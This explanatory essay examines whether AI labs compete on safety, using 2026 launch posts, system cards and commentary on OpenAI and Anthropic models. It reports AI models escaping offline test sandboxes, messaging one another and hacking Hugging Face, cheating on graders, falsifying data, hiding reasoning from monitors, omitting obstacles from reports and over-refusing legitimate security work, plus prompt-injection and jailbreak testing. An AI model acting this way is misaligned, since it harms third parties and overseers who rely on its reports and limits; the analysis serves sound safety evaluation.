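# Which attributes AI labs compete on, and whether safety is one of them

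## What it means to compete on safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers on what their models can do, what they cost and how fast they run. Some also advertise that their models are safe. Competition is most intense among the frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models, and what a lab advertises can change within weeks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched two flagship models eleven weeks apart in 2026. The first launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 3), called the product "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model does what its developer and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The second post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 17), led with professional work and lower cost.

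OpenAI's main rivals are Anthropic, which sells Claude Fable 5.2, and Google, which sells the Gemini family. xAI, with its Grok models, and several Chinese developers also compete with them. OpenAI now offers GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding projects and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. All these labs have three kinds of buyer. Individuals subscribe monthly or use a free version. Companies buy accounts for their staff, or connect their own software to a model through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Governments buy for their agencies and can also make rules for everyone else. In all three groups, the person who pays may not be the person who uses the model, as when an employer pays for its staff or a parent pays for a child.

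"Safety" can mean several different things, and without distinguishing them it is hard to say whether safety helps sell a model or whether labs and buyers treat it as a drawback.

### Five things sold as safety

Reliability for the user means that the model gives correct answers and an honest account of its own work. Labs measure it partly by the rate of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Such failures first hurt the buyer, who acts on a wrong report or pays for the same work twice,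 and may then hurt the buyer's own clients.

Security and privacy concern the buyer's data and accounts. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. Another is that the lab, which handles every request, might keep or lose what it receives. These failures again harm the buyer first, along with the people whose records the buyer holds. For example, a hospital that leaks files through an AI tool harms its patients, who had no say in choosing the tool.

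Safety includes protecting vulnerable users, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, who often have never compared models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides. Another suit alleged that the chatbot's exchanges with a psychologically troubled user had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, which would mean the harm reached someone outside the conversation. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and guides people toward real-world support.

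Safeguards against misuse are aimed at the few customers who want to do damage. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities on its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both November models reach "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. When a safeguard against misuse fails, the victim is the owner of the computer that an attacker breaks into. Economists call this third-party harm, meaning damage to people who neither sold nor bought the product. Honest customers gain little directly from these safeguards and may be hindered by them. OpenAI said that its tighter cyber safeguards also restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

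Alignment concerns harm that a model does when there is no attacker and the user has no ill intent. The September launch came after an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*). OpenAI said that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were responsible, and Fast Company's Sullivan corrected a story that had linked Astra to the incident. OpenAI drew on the incident to build a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its public service, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

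The victim in the Hugging Face incident was an outsider, but a misaligned model can also harm its buyer. A week after the launch, OpenAI published a sales post for businesses, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, which describes a test of how models behave when they operate a computer. The test covers mishaps such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too broadly or deleting data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The post includes this result, which concerns harm to the businesses themselves, but omits the result of the test that drew on the Hugging Face incident.

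Labs draw the lines between these five differently. A system card is a lab's report on a model's safety and capability tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks in one chapter, "Robustness". The launch post goes further and lists the model's hallucination score among the alignment results. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to break its rules. Engineers have reason to group jailbreaks with prompt injection, since both get the model to disregard its instructions. For a buyer they are nearly opposites, because in a prompt injection a stranger attacks the user, while in a jailbreak the user attacks the safeguards, possibly to hurt a stranger. Who gets hurt matters more in a market than which technique is used, because buyers have a much weaker reason to pay for protecting strangers than for protecting themselves.

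### Differentiators and entry requirements

Buyers can care about an attribute without choosing a product because of it. An attribute is a differentiator if buyers choose one seller over another because of it, and an entry requirement if they won't consider a seller without it but don't favor sellers that have more of it. A lab that keeps improving on a differentiator should keep gaining customers, whereas improving on an entry requirement wins customers only once, when the lab reaches the level that buyers insist on.

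OpenAI uses cost per task to set itself apart from competitors. It said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Zero data retention, a contract term under which the lab keeps no copy of a customer's requests and answers, looks more like an entry requirement. OpenAI offers it to API customers who qualify and obtain approval. A bank whose lawyers insist on the term will rule out any lab that refuses it, then presumably choose among the rest on other grounds.

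Buyers may also see an attribute as a drawback. If a model's safeguards make it decline a security researcher's legitimate work, the researcher has a reason to switch to another model, and the lab could lose a sale.

A lab can also set a safety threshold for itself. Rojas reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it after internal testing found that the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. No buyer had rejected the model, so this was not a requirement imposed by the market. The decision set OpenAI back commercially, since the first upgrade to its September flagship did not arrive until November 17. Safety can thus determine what a lab sells without attracting customers, though a reputation for such decisions might attract some later.

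### What a buyer can find out

Buyers can choose only by what they can judge, so economists classify the attributes of goods by whether and when buyers can judge them. Phillip Nelson's 1970 paper "Information and Consumer Behavior" distinguished search attributes, which buyers can judge before purchase, from experience attributes, which they can judge only through use (Subwiki, *Experience good*). Michael Darby and Edi Karni's 1973 paper "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" added credence attributes, which buyers cannot judge even after use (Subwiki, *Credence good*).

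A model's list price is a search attribute because anybody can look it up. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

How well a model works on a long task is an experience attribute. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers of the November models encountered unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing replies. The models' impressive benchmark results had not revealed these problems. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the user experience could still improve.

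Darby and Karni's typical example of credence attributes was repair services, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A motorist can tell that the car runs again but may not be able to tell whether it needed the new part, and the mechanic may profit from that ignorance. According to *The Economics of Credence Goods*, customers may be unable to tell whether they got the quality they needed, and sometimes they cannot even tell which quality they got. AI users face the second problem too. Under the *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter believed that there was just one model this time but added that "you never know what's being routed to what behind the scenes".

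Alignment is the clearest credence attribute of an AI model. A company can use a model for a year without incident and still learn little about how it would behave with wide permissions, an impossible task and nobody watching. The comparison with the mechanic fails here, because the theory of credence goods assumes an expert seller who can diagnose what the customer needs. A lab knows more about its model than its customers do, but its knowledge also has gaps, so it may sincerely advertise a model as aligned and be wrong. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra in turn showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that it more often appeared to recognize that it was being tested. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of alignment if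 the model may have noticed the test.

The other four kinds of safety differ in how easily customers can judge them. Reliability is largely an experience attribute, since users who check the work will catch many of the errors. Privacy is mostly a credence attribute, because no customer can inspect a lab's servers to confirm that it deleted a request. The protection of vulnerable users lies somewhere between, because a parent can try out a chatbot's age settings but can hardly stage a crisis to see how it responds. Customers never see the attacks that a misuse safeguard stopped, so its benefit is a credence attribute, but its drawback is an experience attribute because they notice at once when it blocks their own work. Ordinary use will therefore tend to make the safeguard look worse than it is.

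### Four signs of competition

Four signs together show whether labs compete on an attribute: labs advertise it, buyers can compare it across labs, buyers use it to decide which lab to choose or how much to pay, and rival labs copy it.

Advertising is the weakest of these. A lab can add a line about safety to a launch post with almost no effort, and the line mainly shows what the lab believes buyers want to hear. It is still some evidence, because space at the top of an announcement is limited and a lab that uses it for alignment has to leave something else out.

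To compare models from different sellers, someone has to run the same test on all of them. The September launch post reports six coding results, all with scores for rival models. It also reports six alignment results, but only the computer-use test includes rivals' scores. Astra's rate of unintended outcomes on that test was 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI designed the test and ran it internally, so buyers have to take the ranking on trust.

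The most important sign that labs compete on an attribute is that buyers choose or pay for models because of it. This is also the hardest sign to observe, because whoever buys Astra gets its coding ability, price and alignment together, and the sale doesn't show which of them mattered. Customer testimonials help only a little, since the lab selects them. In the September post, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, praised Astra for identifying assumptions without adequate support. That is safety in the sense of reliability, the kind that protects the buyer. Stronger evidence would be a contract that makes a safety term a condition of the purchase, customers who leave after a safety failure, or a buyer who pays more for a safer version of the same product.

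When labs copy something a rival offers, it suggests they think it wins customers. Price is again a clear example. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and the current flagships of both labs cost $8 and $40. If safety won customers in the same way, labs would adopt each other's safeguards and publish results on each other's tests. Copying alone is not conclusive, because a law or a shared fear of lawsuits can push every lab to adopt the same measure even if no buyer asked for it. Copying also tends to end the advantage that prompted it, since a safeguard that every lab offers becomes an entry requirement and no longer sets any of them apart. To distinguish a safeguard that once won customers from one that never did, one has to know which lab offered it first and whether that lab gained customers before the others followed.

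## What launch announcements put first

A lab's own launch post is usually the fullest advertisement that a new model gets. The lab alone chooses the opening claim, the order of topics and which test results to print, and many readers will stop after the opening. The table compares four posts from 2026, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17. For each post, the table gives the claim in the first sentence, the order of the sections after the introduction, the places where safety comes up, and the models the lab compares with its own.

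| Launch | First sentence | Order of sections | Where safety comes up | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 9) | A model "made safe for general use" | Capabilities, customer feedback, safeguards, restricted version, availability | First sentence; last of eight topics under capabilities; a section of its own | "Other leading models" on benchmarks; Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 on alignment |
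| GPT-6 Astra (September 3) | "The world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Computer use, professional work, coding, science, cybersecurity, alignment, availability | First sentence; sixth of seven sections; seventh of nine results tables | Claude and Gemini models |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9) | Models for "the most daunting technical challenges" | Performance and efficiency, coding, cybersecurity, science and engineering, safety and alignment, data privacy, availability | Third paragraph of the introduction; fifth of seven sections | Fable 5.1, on speed |
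| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 17) | A model "for your hardest projects" and one for everyday work | Everyday work, professional documents, computer use and web design, efficiency and code, cybersecurity, safety and alignment, pricing | Sixth of seven sections | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6 Astra |

All four posts place the safety section after the capabilities and before the terms of sale. Between September and November, OpenAI changed the opening of its posts but did not demote safety. Alignment was already sixth of seven sections in September, and in November safety comes after work quality, computer use, efficiency and cybersecurity.

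Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.1, two days before GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* introduces that version as "our most capable model for coding and knowledge work". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported an unchanged base price, a 75% cut in the cost of reusing information the model has already processed, and new safeguards for business customers. Axios suggested that this could be how labs now release models, because they had to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model.

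### Why Fable 5 opened with safety

Anthropic opened its announcement by presenting Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". Mythos is Anthropic's name for a class of models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the company had released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the newer Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass some requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Calling it "safe" helped Anthropic sell the model, but mainly by announcing that customers could now buy a capability the company had been withholding.

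In the second paragraph, Anthropic described that capability, claiming leading results in software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research, and gave examples. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Fable 5 also finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only what appeared on the screen. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

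Alignment came last among these topics, and the claim was much more modest. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, "similar to that of Opus 4.8", and the company expected the same of Fable 5. Keeping misbehavior steady while capability rises may be an achievement, but it gives an Opus customer no reason to upgrade. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Anthropic responded by promising a "lower overall cost per task".

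Anthropic made bolder claims about its safeguards against misuse. An outside partner found Fable 5's protection against harmful cybersecurity requests the most robust of any model it had tested. In the same section, the company conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users, and it promised to reduce the number of harmless requests they catch by mistake. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Fable 5 as a version that "limits what users can do in an unprecedented way".

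Anthropic's later summaries of Fable 5 were even further from the June opening. When the company restored access to the model after suspending it, the product page described it as "5th-generation intelligence" for coding and professional work. In another line, Anthropic announced changes to the biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives. The absence of the word "safe" proves little by itself, because one-line summaries leave out a great deal. The second line is more telling, because Anthropic treated a safeguard that interferes less often as an improvement worth announcing.

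By November the explanation for Fable's release had moved to the third paragraph. Anthropic wrote that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users, while organizations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. The reasoning was the same as in June, but it was no longer news because a Fable model had been on sale for months. The introduction led with difficult software migrations, three working electronic devices the models designed from scratch, and a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

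### How OpenAI sold alignment in September

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra opened by presenting alignment alongside intelligence. The introduction explained how customers would benefit from alignment, as quoted in 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*: "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". OpenAI then cited the test it had built after its earlier model hacked Hugging Face.

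Delegation was central to Astra. OpenAI devoted the first section to computer use, in which the model operates ordinary programs by itself, and listed jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, arranging a calendar and installing software. OpenAI claimed progress in the speed, accuracy and safety of computer use in a single sentence. Safety matters here because a model that works inside a customer's real accounts can do damage that a chatbot confined to conversation cannot. In the section on professional work, OpenAI promised that when instructions leave a gap, Astra asks a question if the answer could change the result, continues with the parts that do not depend on it, and waits for the user on important decisions.

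Both passages are about alignment, meaning that the model does what the user intends, but OpenAI presented this as better work. A buyer who wants fewer mistakes in customer records would care about it even with no interest in AI safety as a field.

The section on alignment opened with similar qualities. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI's claim that Astra excels at "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently". But OpenAI also acknowledged in that section that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and warned that its extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In the API, a task that triggers such a check stops. These disclosures do little to sell the model, so this part of the post probably served researchers and regulators as much as customers.

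OpenAI's results tables made it much harder to compare models from different labs on alignment than on capability. OpenAI printed 40 results in nine tables. Only one of the six alignment results included a score for a Claude or Gemini model, compared with 26 of the other 34. Rival scores were also missing from three of the four science and health results and both long-context results.

A comparison can also count against the lab that publishes it. A Claude model scored higher than Astra on five of the 26 results. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Three of those five results were for coding, although OpenAI called Astra the best model yet for software engineering. A skeptical developer could dispute that claim using OpenAI's own tables, but would find far less to dispute in the claim to be the world's most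 aligned model.

OpenAI also changed its emphasis for different audiences. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested at the press briefing that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The forum announcement for developers, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, kept "aligned" in its title but opened with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast."

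In its sales post for businesses a week later, OpenAI repeated the phrase "most intelligent and aligned" and then made three main arguments for Astra: complex work, useful work per dollar, and "safety and control". Safety came last again, but it was now one of three arguments instead of one of seven sections. OpenAI also described practical controls, which an employer can try out, unlike alignment itself. Administrators could restrict the model to approved websites and applications, manage uploads and downloads, and require a person's approval before consequential actions. Businesses could start with narrow permissions and widen them over time.

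### What changed by November

OpenAI subtitled its GPT-6.2 announcement "A new standard for professional work". In the first sentence, it assigned Astra to the hardest projects and Sol to everyday work. In the second, it promised better results from fewer output tokens, so that customers could get more done within their usage limits.

OpenAI compared the new Astra with other models on performance and cost. Newsroom America, citing OpenAI, reports that Astra beat its September predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. On a test of legal assignments, it more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate at about a sixth of the cost. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. That disclosure is about how much caution the model requires,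 and it gives businesses little reason to buy it.

The opening may have changed for several reasons, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which. OpenAI may have had less to boast about. In his commentary on the safety documentation, Mowshowitz found that the November models more often left known obstacles out of their reports, and a lab is unlikely to headline an attribute on which its new model got worse. Anthropic's launch the week before may also have played a part. Willison observed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, which would have made it easier for OpenAI to compete on cost than on raw intelligence.

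The timing of the Hugging Face incident suggests a third reason for putting safety in the first sentence, which is that the lab had already given people cause to worry. Thurrott reports that OpenAI said in August, the month before GPT-6 Astra's launch, that it would reassess how it develops frontier models. Customers and officials had a new reason to wonder whether OpenAI could control its products, and the September headline addressed that doubt. Similarly, before Fable 5, Anthropic had spent two months explaining why it would not sell a Mythos model to the public.

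Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, though. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra also each began a new generation, while Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 were upgrades to models already on sale. Labs may simply make broader claims about a new generation than about an upgrade. Separating the two explanations would require an upgrade that followed a public safety failure, or a new generation that arrived in a quiet period.

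### The attributes that recur

All four posts cover coding, science and some form of professional work, such as legal drafting, financial analysis or making slides. The emphasis on professional work began before 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the smartest generally available and singled out "real-world knowledge work tasks", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing 'professional' assistance*. The American Bazaar quotes OpenAI's post as saying that the average business user of ChatGPT saved 40 to 60 minutes a day. Both OpenAI posts give computer use its own section and neither Anthropic post does, so OpenAI may see a particular advantage there.

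Labs increasingly advertise cost per task instead of cost per token. A model with a high price per token can still be cheap if it finishes the job with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI made it for Astra in September. In November both labs cut their list prices by a fifth. Willison points out that OpenAI's discount was larger for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and can reuse. Its price fell from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. Long tasks reuse the same material repeatedly, so this cut helps the customers who delegate most.

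Labs charge extra for speed more openly than for any other attribute. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra at up to twice the standard speed for twice the price. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 produced output up to 30% faster than its predecessor. The company also sold a mode up to 2.5 times as fast for double the standard rate, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens.

Neither lab put a comparable price on safety. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5, which has all its safeguards, as for Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos 5, neither the equal prices nor the two models' sales show directly how much customers like or dislike the safeguards.

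Unusually, labs use launch announcements to advertise cybersecurity skills that they keep from most buyers. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test without the safeguards of the public service, where Astra refuses to write even a demonstration attack. Anthropic likewise announced that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, but limited it to selected organizations. Such claims may still impress buyers as evidence of general ability, and they also justify the safeguards placed on those buyers' use.

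Launch announcements now give less prominence to context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and within weeks Anthropic announced Claude 2.1 with a limit of 200,000. Google made a context window of up to a million tokens the main news of Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. By December 2025 "understanding long contexts" was one item in a list of GPT-5.2's improvements, between images and tool use. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's limit of 1,050,000 tokens among the specifications in its forum announcement, and the launch post gave the long-context results in the eighth of its nine tables.

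Customers still need the abilities that long context windows were meant to provide, but labs now describe them as endurance on long tasks. Anthropic said that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" and that its lead over the company's other models grew with the length of the task. Letting Fable 5 keep notes in files improved its play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. OpenAI introduced a similar feature for coding, which lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. Context length seems to have set models apart until large windows became common, when it became a basic requirement. Labs then began to promote what a model could accomplish with a large window.

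Alignment has not followed that course. OpenAI mentioned it in the opening of GPT-6 Astra's launch post but not in the opening of GPT-6.2's, eleven weeks later. That was too soon for rivals to have matched it and made it ordinary.

### What launch posts reveal about sales

A launch post is weak evidence of what customers want, because a lab leads with attributes where it is ahead as well as those buyers value. OpenAI's emphasis on cost in November fits both explanations. People who aren't customers also read these posts, including journalists, officials, investors and prospective employees, and a claim about alignment may be meant mainly for them.

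Journalists also leave out part of the message. 9to5Google put "most intelligent and aligned" in its headline, but the first sentence of its article described Astra only as "the world's most intelligent". The replies to OpenAI's forum announcement were mostly about when people would get access and whether it would include the API. One commenter raised safeguards, remarking sarcastically that everyone must be excited to see refusals of cybersecurity requests rise from about 50% to 94%. Developers who post on a forum are not typical customers, but there was no sign in these replies that the headline about alignment had won anyone over.

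Launch posts can also omit what users notice first, as early complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Willison quotes a pre-release review by the developer Theo Browne, who asked the model to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. After two hours, it stopped to ask which of two obscure video file names one of its own helper programs should use. A customer deciding whether to keep paying for Astra may care more about such interruptions than about any benchmark score.

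Customer testimonials come closer to showing why customers buy. Niko Grupen of Harvey, the legal AI company, appeared in both OpenAI launches. In September he praised GPT-6 Astra for working like a careful lawyer. In November, Newsroom America quoted him as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many legal benchmark tasks with 34.5% fewer output tokens. His praise moved from care to output, as did the openings of OpenAI's announcements. Harvey's priorities may have changed in those eleven weeks, but OpenAI is at least as likely to have chosen quotations to suit each launch.

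Anthropic and OpenAI are also only two of the companies selling models. Google, xAI and the Chinese labs have different customers and reputations, and a lab that gives away its model weights or sells mainly through its own office software may have other reasons to mention or omit safety. Even a complete collection of launch posts would not show who bought a model after reading one.

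## How labs turn safety into a number

OpenAI backed its September headline about alignment with a single comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Labs make every such figure in much the same way. They pick a behavior, write test cases in which it could appear, run the model on them many times, have a person or another model grade the results, and choose something to compare the score with. Each of these choices can change the number, sometimes by more than switching models would.

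### The test built from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, the model must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. There were 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of them may have no solution.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when the models got stuck, copies that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways onto the internet and left messages for one another in an internal software service. They searched other companies' systems for answers and broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws, obtaining a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on July 20 and acknowledged its part the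 next day.

An unreleased research model did most of this, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the copies had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. About 93% of the exercises they discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

OpenAI then built a test around that situation. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and planted a second flag outside the assigned target, in the surrounding test system. Reaching this decoy, or honeypot, takes about as much effort as solving an easier exercise, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. A model fails if it mounts a substantial attack on the decoy. The test therefore measures only whether a model that cannot finish a hacking task will attack something nearby that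 nobody told it to attack.

Sol's 48% also comes from tests without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that applied to Sol's 48%, its rate in ChatGPT would be below 0.5%, and customers would see a much smaller gap between the two models than in the headline.

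OpenAI compared Astra only with its own models, not with Claude or Gemini models, and published no honeypot score for the research model behind most of the incident. The result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation, but it can't support the claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world, because a rival might also score zero.

Even Sol's figure varies, from 48% in the launch post to 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% in a rerun that OpenAI added on September 22, after slightly updating the test. Astra scored zero each time.

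### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore about 3% after a hundred clean trials and 0.3% after a thousand.

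The system card doesn't give the number of runs in its discussion of the honeypot, but a minimum can be inferred from another result of the same test. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs. One run in 400 would be 0.25%, so a rate that rounds to 0.2% requires more than 400 runs. If the zero comes from the same runs, the upper bound is below 0.75%.

That calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they probably aren't, because they reuse a limited set of exercises and only two planted services. In an extreme case, 400 runs might be 40 exercises tried ten times each, with the model treating an exercise the same way every time. That would leave only 40 independent trials and raise the bound to about 7%. This is still far below 48%, so Astra's improvement on Sol is real. It is doubtful, however, that these results show how Astra would behave elsewhere. Six days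 after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Rare failures are easy to miss in a small test. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

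### Four kinds of score

Automated audits cover the widest range of behavior. In Anthropic's version, one model simulates the users and the environment in many invented scenarios, and another reads the transcripts and scores the tested model for misbehavior such as deceiving people or helping with misuse. Anthropic then combines the scores into an overall score for misaligned behavior. A single average is convenient for a launch post, but it can stay the same when a model becomes more willing to help criminals if the model also becomes more honest.

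OpenAI also tests models in conditions closer to ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use, had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, and used a monitoring model to flag misbehavior. Sol received 73 serious flags, for actions such as deleting data without approval, and Astra received 34, a 53% reduction. The size of the reduction is uncertain because there were so few flags. If each flag is an independent event, the 95% range is about 30% to 69%.

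For prompt injection, testers count how often a model obeys hidden instructions. The result depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works 0.6% of the time will succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 9% of the time, so a lab can make the same weakness look small or large by choosing which figure to report. OpenAI published both kinds. On its internal test, resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. The security company Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the success rate over 15 attempts at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, only a threefold drop.

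Labs test resistance to misuse by sending a model harmful requests, often disguised, and counting how many it refuses. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised cybersecurity requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, while Sol refused 59.0%. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol was bound to do badly because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned more than known tricks.

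A refusal rate means little by itself, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, therefore also measured how often models refused harmless requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

Labs also report how hard people tried to break a safeguard. Anthropic said that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many kinds of forbidden request. In the same passage, it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress toward one in a brief trial. The same number of hours can be a stronger or weaker test depending on who the testers are.

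The fourth kind of score counts false statements. The 4.2% "hallucination" rate in Astra's launch post appears to cover only misleading claims about what the model itself can do, though the label suggests factual errors in general. OpenAI says its capability-hallucination test measures such claims, and the threefold improvement it reports matches the fall from 12.2% to 4.2%. OpenAI measured factual errors with another test, built from conversations in which users had already flagged a mistake. That test is therefore a fair way to compare two models on hard cases but a poor guide to how often either is wrong in normal use.

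### Scores that compare rival labs

In the computer-use test where Astra beat Anthropic's models, OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic software, without the extra protections its own customers normally get. This compares the models under equal conditions, but it doesn't test them with the protections that customers buy with them.

Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark is the closest thing to a shared standard. OpenAI reported a score on it for Astra, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reported the best result anyone had obtained by then. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, its most robust model yet on the benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says Fable 5.1 is roughly an order of magnitude better than Astra at resisting prompt injection and praises the measure as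 one that labs can usefully compete on. OpenAI left prompt injection out of the alignment table in its launch post, so the score, which favored a rival, stayed in the system card, where few buyers would see it.

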